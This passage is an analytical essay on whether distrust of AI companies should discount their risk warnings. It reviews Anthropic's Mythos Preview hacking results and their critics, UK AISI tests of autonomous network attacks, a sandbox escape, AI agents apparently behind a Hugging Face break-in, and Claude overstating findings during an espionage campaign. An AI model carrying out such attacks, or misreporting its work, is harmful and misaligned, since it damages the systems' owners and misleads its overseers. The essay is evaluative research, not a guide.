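Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the test data, the tool could therefore partly rely on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, which it couldn't do for patients nobody had diagnosed yet.

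Suppose a hospital manager thinks a tool like this has a 70% chance of working. If it doesn't work, patients will suffer only if doctors rely on it, and she puts the chance of that at 50%. She therefore estimates the risk to patients at 50% of 30%, or 15%. If she becomes more sceptical and gives the tool only a 40% chance of working, her estimate doubles to 30%, though the actual danger hasn't changed. If the manufacturer then runs a sales campaign that makes doctors 90% likely to rely on the tool, the actual danger increases, and her estimate rises to 54%.

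Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known critics of AI hype, but they still think AI does serious harm. In 2023 their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, attacked the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* called part of the letter criti-hype, because that part took OpenAI's claims about its model GPT-4 at face value. The article also listed dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor considered real. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41 of them. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, a habit known as automation bias, and a chatbot that writes plausible sentences encourages it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that hackers could trick AI assistants into revealing personal data, because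 existing models were already vulnerable.

Ethics Unwrapped (2025), an ethics-education site at the University of Texas, collects more examples of this kind from recent books. The makers of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, advertised 97% accuracy, but 87 to 91% of its alerts were false alarms. Toronto used an AI tool, supposedly more than 90% accurate, to predict whether the water at its beaches was safe, and kept beaches open on 64% of the days when it wasn't. Toronto's two figures can both be true. If the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100, a tool that gets every safe day right but misses six of the unsafe ones is still 94% accurate.

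Distrust of hype makes warnings like these more persuasive. It also gives some protection, since a doctor who doubts the sepsis tool will keep examining the patient. But it doesn't make a warning about superintelligence more persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI that pursues the wrong goals a "speculative" risk and would prefer that governments worry about discrimination, job losses and surveillance. Their readers may become quite frightened of AI and still dismiss most of what Anthropic says about it.

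### What Anthropic showed, and what it couldn't

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview depended on the model's cybersecurity capabilities, and the company published technical evidence of them on the day of the announcement. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that they put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read, experiment and write a report. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy of the model weed out trivial findings.

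Mythos Preview appeared to be a large improvement over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight, and woke up to a complete attack.

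Outsiders could check some of these claims. Carlini and colleagues described the OpenBSD flaw precisely enough for a competent programmer to follow the faulty arithmetic. But over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of its documents on selected findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing even one letter produces a different string. Anthropic promised to release each document once the disclosure process was over, within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had possessed that exact document in April. Until then, no one could use the hash to check whether the flaw was serious, or even real.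 Because the hashes covered only selected findings, readers also couldn't use them to work out how many failures there had been.

Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of serious flaws rested on a sample. The company's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were similar, there would be over a thousand additional critical flaws. But the remaining reports may differ, because the company sent the contractors the findings it considered most severe.

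In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-writer David Lie (2026) compared the published results to a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model had reported flaws that weren't there. A small team can sort 1,000 real flaws from 100 imaginary ones in a few weeks, but if there are 50,000 imaginary ones, the model has mostly created work for experts. They wrote that, in research on similar models, the ones that caught nearly every real bug also invented plausible bugs in correct code.

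Carlini and colleagues had a good way to confirm one large class of flaws. When a program misuses its memory, a standard testing tool can detect the error automatically, so the model can't simply make it up. They had not yet encountered a false alarm of this kind in FFmpeg. They acknowledged that they had concentrated on memory flaws partly because these are easy to verify. That was sensible for their purposes, but it left open how the model performed on flaws that are harder to check.

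### How critics read the restriction

Anthropic limited the model to roughly 50 organisations, which kept it from most criminals but also from most people who might have contradicted the company. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like this in their newsletter in 2023, arguing that exaggerated fears would lead companies to restrict access to their models and make the risks harder to study.

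The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a friend in cybersecurity to whom the announcement seemed "overhyped". The friend accepted some of the results but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much humans had helped. Parmy Olson, who also suspected marketing, admitted in The Straits Times that it was hard to tell how far the warnings were scaremongering without some insight into the model.

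In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, dated April 13, Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked", because reporters were repeating the company's talking points. Four days later, in his essay with Lie, he described the decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness", which is compatible with his earlier judgment.

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that Anthropic might be building excitement for a model that wasn't ready to sell. It also pointed out that Mythos Preview's 72% success rate in the Firefox tests was on a simulated browser without some of Firefox's defences, and that nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. Without those two flaws, its success rate was 4.4%.

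Anthropic had run that second test itself, so the critic's best number came from the company he was telling readers to distrust. Using it is consistent with that distrust, because a company that wants to impress people has very little reason to invent 4.4%, though it has good reason to publish 72%.

Marcus made a similar complaint about the missing defences in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that Anthropic had given the model a much easier job than a real attacker would face, with the browser's "sandboxing" turned off. (A sandbox confines a program so that a successful attack on it can't spread to the rest of the machine.) He felt that "we were played". Carlini and colleagues did report a separate case in which the model combined four flaws and escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. That would answer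 much of Marcus's objection for readers who trust Anthropic's account.

Even undisputed figures supported different conclusions. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark where Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%, which he considered solid, incremental progress. But the failure rate fell from 33.4% to 16.9%, so the new model failed about half as often. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* advises readers to believe large differences between models and be wary of small ones, because a developer can pick flattering benchmarks from the dozens available. Readers can still disagree about whether a 16.5-point difference is large.

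The most damaging objection came from the security company Aisle. According to Schneier, it reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Marcus cited similar results, though he noted the models had worked on a simplified version of the task. In The Tech Report's interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, Schneier said the evidence so far might not support talk of a step change.

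If Aisle was right, Anthropic had exaggerated its lead over everyone else, but that should not reassure the hospital administrator. The capability in her formula is that of any model a criminal could get, and Aisle's result suggested that criminals could already get quite capable ones. Showing that one company's model is not uniquely dangerous can raise the estimate of danger, if the reason is that other models are nearly as good.

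Schneier and Marcus both seem to have recognized that Mythos could be dangerous even if the publicity about it was exaggerated. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, written at the end of April, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) expected that some old banking and airline systems would not get patches in time, and that there might be "a few years of constant hacks". Marcus thought Mythos might wreak havoc even if it remained unreliable outside coding and mathematics, and he wanted governments to oversee what companies may release.

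### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, ran its own experiments on Mythos Preview. The hardest one the model completed was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

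The institute's ten attempts are too few to measure reliability. Three succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. But even one success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

The simulation was easier than a real attack on a careful company. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had got inside, but couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers along the way.

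Tom Quinn, reporting for the technology site DIGIT, wrote that it was still unclear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed. This is a fair summary of what the institute said about well-defended systems, but it understates the institute's other findings. A great many real organisations run small, weakly defended systems, and the result was fairly bad news for them.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. These results confirm both Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread and Schneier's argument that there was no reason to think Anthropic's model unique.

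### Whether the critics changed their minds

Schneier and Marcus had not changed their views two months after the announcement. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The British results don't refute him, because they mainly concern attacks on a poorly defended network. A model could lead at such attacks without being the best at finding unknown flaws in well-tested software.

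Schneier was also puzzled that so few of the flaws in Anthropic's latest progress report had patches, and he objected to the company's refusal to release details. Another critic, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, pointed out that only 75 of the 530 flaws Anthropic had disclosed had patches. According to Ottenheimer, Anthropic said that the 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, that some fixes go unannounced, and that maintainers had too much to do. He accepted that these reasons might explain delays but thought that a model able to find a flaw should also supply the fix. The low number of patches is a reason to ask for more information, but it is weak evidence that the flaws were imaginary, because overworked volunteers can take months to fix real ones.

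Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took it as confirmation of his suspicions when Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale in June. He described the company's method as "scare, hype, release" and traced it back to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. But the public didn't get the model that Anthropic had withheld. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic launched two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with unusually strict limits on what users could do. The release also followed the plan Anthropic had announced in April, when it said it eventually wanted to offer such models widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. The release came within about two months, though, and an outsider who distrusted Anthropic's tests in April would have had the same reason to distrust its judgment that the safeguards were ready.

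### A spy campaign and a break-in

Listeners might expect firmer evidence when a company warns about an attack that has already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions.

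Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used or the fingerprints of their malicious files, which other defenders can search for in their own records. Without them, an organisation couldn't use the report to check whether it had been a target, and nobody outside Anthropic could match its account to an attack they had seen. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, such as protecting the victims. But the most striking claim, that the AI had done most of the work, depended on the company's own records and its own way of counting. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. A sceptic can accept this admission fairly easily, because it made the attack less impressive.

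News of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came first from the victim. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's later technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. For those four days, no AI company was using the attack to show how powerful its model was. Hugging Face also had good reason not to invent a security failure, because it looks after other people's data.

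A listener who hears a forecast has to estimate whether the capability exists and whether it will cause harm. After a confirmed attack, the harm has happened, so whoever or whatever carried it out must have had the ability. Only the cause remained in doubt, and for that the public depended on OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation in August, but an outside group can hardly study what a company's agents did without the company's records. Still, OpenAI was admitting to something that could bring lawsuits and official inquiries.

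### What a distrustful listener can keep

A listener who assumes that Anthropic shades everything in its own favour has to set aside much of its case: the total number of flaws, the severity ratings for flaws nobody else has examined, the choice of examples, and the estimate of how much of the espionage the AI carried out. These claims may all be true, but believing them requires trusting the company.

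A listener who distrusts AI developers can still accept the flaw in OpenBSD as real, because the maintainers had to fix it. They can accept the low score on Firefox, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to make it up. They can also accept the British results, though a government tester sees only the models that a company agrees to share. And they can accept that the break-in at Hugging Face happened, because that would be true even if OpenAI had never mentioned it.

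The hospital administrator's doubts about Anthropic should therefore affect only part of her estimate. The British tests show that an AI model can take over a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access. If her network is like that, she has no good reason to halve her belief in this finding. If it has active defenders and good alarms, the tests couldn't show whether the model would succeed, and most of the remaining evidence comes from the companies.

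## Whether past alarms make people ignore new ones

The hospital administrator can't rerun Anthropic's tests, so she may judge a new warning by how earlier ones turned out. If AI companies have called their models dangerous before and nothing much happened, she may decide that the next announcement isn't worth her time. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Hardly anyone has measured it for AI. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where officials issue thousands of warnings and can soon check whether the storm arrived.

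### How often a useful warning can be wrong

Forecasters keep score with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings after which the event doesn't happen. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, put it at about 75% for American tornado warnings. That sounds like a dreadful record, but whether it is depends on what people lose by taking a warning seriously. Protecting yourself is worthwhile when

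probability × loss > cost

or, dividing both sides by the loss, when the probability is greater than cost ÷ loss.

Suppose protection costs $1 and the disaster would cost an unprotected person $20. Protection is then worth buying whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If warnings are wrong nine times in ten, the chance of disaster after each one is still 10%, twice that threshold. Someone who heeds ten such warnings spends $10 and avoids a $20 loss on average, which leaves them $10 better off than someone who ignores all ten.

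The rule assumes that protection works perfectly. If protection prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10% and the same warnings only break even. The cost also has to include everything people give up. Ugarov (2023) counts the value of the time families spend sheltering from tornadoes that never come. He estimates that warnings giving a probability, instead of a yes or no, would reduce both deaths and the total cost of that time, even though people would probably spend more hours in shelters.

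For AI, the rule leads to very different decisions depending on what action the warning recommends. Installing a security patch takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if the company that reported the flaw exaggerates most of the time. Halting the training of new models would be extremely expensive, so it requires a higher probability or a larger loss. The rule is not much help with extinction. If the loss is practically infinite, the threshold is practically zero, and a listener would have to act on every prediction of the end of the world, however baseless. The argument then has to be about whether the probability is credible at all.

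### Two laboratory experiments

People may not put up with many false alarms, even if they should. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose 1984 book on false alarms is a standard reference in this field, studied this by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In one design, the warning came in three stages, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves before the shock was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz wanted to separate two things that a false alarm might weaken, fear and protective behaviour, since a person can stop being afraid and still take precautions out of habit, or stay afraid and do nothing. However, the experimenter controlled the danger as well as the warning, so a cancelled shock taught the volunteers as much about him as about shocks.

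In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants saw a forecast of the overnight temperature, along with advice from a computer, and decided whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment of this kind. In it, salting cost $1,000 a night and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Each participant made this decision for 60 nights, and it froze on 18 of them.

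LeClerc varied how readily the computer advised salting, and the table shows the results at each setting. The missed freezes and total costs follow from his figures. In the last column, 1.00 means people made the same decisions they would have made without advice, and higher numbers mean they followed the advice more.

| Computer advised salt if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Cost of always obeying | Compliance score |
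|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 1.00 |

The best possible advice included 45 warnings, 29 of which were false alarms. A computer with a lower rate of false alarms, 8 in 15 warnings, would have cost the town $15,000 more because it gave no warning on 11 freezing nights.

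LeClerc and Joslyn found a limited cry-wolf effect. People followed the computer with the most false alarms less than the two in the middle, and trusted it least, at 2.33 on a six-point scale against 2.76 for the computer with the fewest. They also largely ignored the computer with the fewest false alarms, probably because it kept advising them to leave the roads untreated on nights when the risk was obvious. Among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Lim and colleagues cite the paper as evidence against a false alarm effect, which seems fair for modest changes in the false alarm ratio but less so for the extreme setting.

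Telling people the probability of freezing worked much better. With the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Someone who knows the chance was 25% has less reason to feel cheated when the night turns out mild.

The participants were psychology students, averaging 19 years old, who played for a few dollars. The false alarm ratio also ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show what happens when nearly every warning is false.

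### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio (a typical difference between areas) went with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

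Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, however, not how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, asking people within weeks of a storm what they had done. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

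This result is puzzling because people had little idea what the ratio was. Most areas had a ratio above 50%, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10. In the full analysis, the actual ratio didn't predict people's beliefs about it, and those beliefs didn't predict what they did. False alarms may weaken people's habit of responding even if they don't keep count. But counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in some way the researchers didn't measure. The 804 people had experienced only 17 storms, so the study compares at most 17 local ratios. Trainor and colleagues asked readers to treat the finding with considerable caution.

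Lim and colleagues then failed to find the effect in a larger sample. They surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to local records. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken action after a warning. People who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. After a false alarm, people mainly reported feeling relieved and grateful.

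The survey relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and few people like to tell a researcher that they ignore tornado warnings. The counties also had very similar false-alarm ratios, averaging about 87%, and nearly a third of the participants lived where every recent warning had been false. If the effect sets in well below that level, the survey would have missed it.

Hurricanes give a different kind of evidence, because evacuating takes days and costs money. The governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for Hurricane Bertha in July 1996 and for Hurricane Fran that September, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents at the entrances of large shops. Dow (1998) reported in *Crying Wolf* that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't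 prove that the first false alarm had no effect, but the false alarm didn't stop many people from leaving the second time.

When Dow and Cutter asked residents whether they would evacuate for another hurricane, 21% said no, and only a few of those blamed earlier false alarms. One complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Far more thought their houses were safe. The largest group, 48%, said it would depend, mostly on the strength and path of the storm. Fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders.

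Dow concluded that earlier false alarms had played only a minor part in people's decisions to evacuate. She also believed that officials had lost much of their credibility. Residents were checking storm tracks on the Weather Channel and deciding for themselves. But she had no survey from before Hurricane Bertha, so the governor may have had little credibility to begin with. Still, something similar could happen with AI. People who are tired of hearing from Altman and Amodei might still be willing to worry about AI if the warnings came from someone else.

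Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for better evidence, but then they miss more storms. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 American forecasters have issued fewer false alarms, but have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given people less time to prepare. Simmons and Sutter calculated that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal damage, so trading one for the other would save nobody. An AI company that has been mocked for a false alarm faces the same trade-off, and might fail to warn people about a model when it should.

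### What counts as a false alarm about AI

A tornado warning covers a specific area and period, and someone later checks whether a tornado touched down. Even so, the public disagrees about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning that forecasters shouldn't have issued. A few in the second group thought forecasters were lying.

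The disagreement is much worse with AI. There is no official list of warnings and no agreed event to check them against, and nobody would be left to confirm an extinction. The counties in Lim and colleagues' survey had averaged about 12 tornado warnings in five years, enough for a resident to form some impression of the local forecasters. A listener has far fewer comparable warnings about AI, and they come from company heads, academics, campaigners and governments, who often contradict each other. One person's failed prediction is very little evidence about another's reliability. Unlike the weather service, the company heads also sell what they are warning about.

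The simplest kind of false alarm is a warning that predicts an outcome by a certain date and turns out to be wrong. Few prominent AI warnings can be checked so easily. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Nobody can call that wrong before 2030, although the lack of a collapse in those jobs so far counts a little against the early end of the range.

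People tend to lose patience with warnings about AI before there has been enough time to test them. *Using fear to sell AI is a bad idea*, a 2024 Financial Times column published in the Irish Times, observed that accountants, designers and software engineers were still employed and that elections had gone ahead, and concluded that the early warnings were "starting to sound like a weird form of marketing". The columnist was writing about a year and a half after attending a party in San Francisco where guests had talked of AI demolishing their way of life, which is a short time for a change on the scale of an industrial revolution.

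A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. If the organisations in Project Glasswing repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and no large wave of attacks follows, critics will say that Anthropic exaggerated and Anthropic will say that the warning worked. One way to decide between them would be to look at organisations that ignored the warning. If hackers leave the unpatched systems alone too, Anthropic probably did exaggerate. Without such a comparison, people could defend any false alarm by saying that the warning prevented the harm.

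### GPT-2

GPT-2 is the false alarm that critics of AI companies mention most often. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, as a program that could continue any text a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the largest because of "concerns about malicious applications".

The dangers OpenAI listed were fairly modest. People might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and noted that other researchers could reproduce the work. But the press described the model as "too dangerous to release", and many people now remember it that way.

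OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. Two recent graduates of Brown University also published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. OpenAI released the original on November 5, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the largest version OpenAI had already released.

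OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was close to a false alarm. OpenAI can't easily claim to have prevented the harm, because anyone could have used a copy of the model from August onwards, and the full release brought no surge of machine-written propaganda. But the warning was early rather than wrong about text generators in general, since within a few years people were using GPT-2's successors for spam, phishing and fake articles, much as OpenAI had described.

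Holding GPT-2 back also did little practical harm. Some researchers waited nine months for a program that made nobody any money, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified the delay. The delay did damage OpenAI's reputation, and perhaps Anthropic's, since Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time. The episode gives listeners some reason to expect that Amodei will worry about a model too soon, but it is weaker evidence that he will worry about the wrong thing.

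### GPT-5 and the moving dates

Unlike weather forecasters, AI companies can make their own warnings less credible by releasing a disappointing product. The Irish Times column argued that frightening talk prepares people to be awed by AI and then let down when they try it. Someone who hears that AI might end the world, and then finds that it can't plan a holiday, may treat that failure as evidence against the warning.

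Something like this happened when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Altman said that using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users thought it was only a modest improvement, and OpenAI quickly brought back the previous model for paying customers because so many people missed it. A few days after the launch, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence, but that the best models from different companies were performing about equally well.

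Sacks was right that this was some evidence against a sudden take-off by one company. But *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of that kind, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, had come out only that April and put the take-off in 2027. It was mostly Altman's sales pitch that failed in August 2025. The launch had even less to do with OpenAI's own warning about GPT-5. As a precaution, the company had decided to treat the model as highly capable in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Office workers' impressions of the chatbot didn't test that. The break-in at Hugging Face bore out warnings about hacking within a year.

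Kokotajlo revised his forecast in November 2025, writing that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that he now expected the crucial developments around 2030. He added that the authors' estimates had been later than 2027 even when they published it, which makes the title rather unfortunate. To a sceptic, this looks like the repeated postponement of a doomsday prophecy.

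Forecast dates have also moved closer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which machines had even odds of outperforming people at every task was 2047. In the next survey, it was 2042. Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move a date closer and sometimes push it back. A forecast deserves distrust if its date always stays the same distance away, whatever has happened in the meantime.

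### The accusation in 2026

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) argues that the AI industry has a long record of warning about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "none of that has come to pass". Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, published the article on October 8 on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that organises marches over AI. He was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone in roughly the next ten years at 10%. Jones argues that neither offered evidence and that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for any.

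Several of the failed predictions he lists weren't warnings. Bill Gates promised in 2004 to get rid of spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg said we would soon live and work in the metaverse, and Elon Musk expected a man on Mars by now. These examples are fair evidence about whether technology executives can predict the future. But an executive who overpromises doesn't obviously exaggerate risks as well, and if he is too optimistic about his products, he might well be too optimistic about their safety.

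Jones calls the threat from AI "very real", and mentions rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. But he complains that constant exaggeration leaves people unable to recognise a serious warning. When a new one arrives, he can't tell "whether it's actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner". His position somewhat resembles that of the South Carolina residents who found the governor's orders of little use but still watched the storm. He gives no data for his claim that the public increasingly doesn't know what to believe, and polls in 2026 still found plenty of concern.

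Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, calls this kind of reasoning the generalized anti-caution argument and answers it with the example of someone taking an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, then says the same about 250 and 500, but each dose proves harmless. The person decides that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that someone who says a danger will arrive eventually, and might arrive now, hasn't made a failed prediction each time it doesn't arrive.

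The story is persuasive partly because Alexander chose the ending. In real life the drug might be harmless at any dose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and otherwise the fatal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps from 100 to 1,000 milligrams. The first step then carries a 5% risk. After five safe steps, the chance that the drug is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the chance that the next step is fatal has risen from 5% to 6.7%, because the remaining danger is spread over five steps instead of ten. The person taking the drug can therefore be right that the friend's general theory looks weaker and still be taking a bigger risk than before.

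Alexander's argument also needs a limit, or it would excuse any warning forever. It works best for speakers who say how likely the danger is at each stage, because their records can then count against them. Hubinger's 10%, which Jones mocks for being a round number, at least lets listeners calculate how much their trust should change. A listener might give Hubinger and a critic who puts the risk at 0.1% an even chance of being right. If humanity is still here after ten years, the listener's confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because Hubinger himself gave humanity a 90% chance of surviving.

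Listeners can never learn much from the record of extinction warnings either, because anyone alive to check it will find that none has come true. Smaller claims by the same people are easier to check. For example, Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet can be checked by September 2027, although he could argue about the result because he said "might".

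## What polls show about distrust and concern

In September 2026, the London research firm Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Pollsters have rarely asked the public so directly whether such warnings are marketing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the firm surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

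Of the same respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, with 17% calling it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Landymore concludes that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are a "loud minority" and that the public mostly believes what AI leaders say. The poll supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because people can fear AI for reasons other than what executives tell them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentions *Terminator* when he talks about machines killing everybody.

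### What the totals can prove

To find out whether distrust goes with less concern, we need to know how many people hold both opinions. Pollsters usually publish only the total for each, but the totals do set limits. If *a*% of people hold one opinion and *b*% hold another, then:

smallest possible overlap = *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative)

largest possible overlap = the smaller of *a* and *b*

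Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must be in both groups, give or take a few points for sampling error. That means at least 64% of the people who distrust the leaders are also concerned about human survival (47 ÷ 74).

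Distrust of AI executives therefore doesn't stop most people from worrying, though it may still make them worry less. Quinnipiac's totals are consistent with anywhere from 47% to 73% of respondents being both distrustful and concerned. At 47%, everyone outside the distrustful group would be concerned, compared with 64% inside it. At 73%, nearly all the distrustful people would be concerned and nobody else would be.

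Politico's totals settle less, because 63 and 26 add up to only 89. The people who call the warnings marketing could all be among those who see little danger, or all among those who see a lot. Each row of this table describes a population that would have produced the published totals:

| Share of all adults who say "marketing" and see at least a moderate risk | Share seeing that risk among the 26% who say "marketing" | Share seeing it among the other 74% |
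|---|---|---|
| 0% (smallest possible) | 0% | 85% |
| 16% (the two opinions are unrelated) | 63% | 63% |
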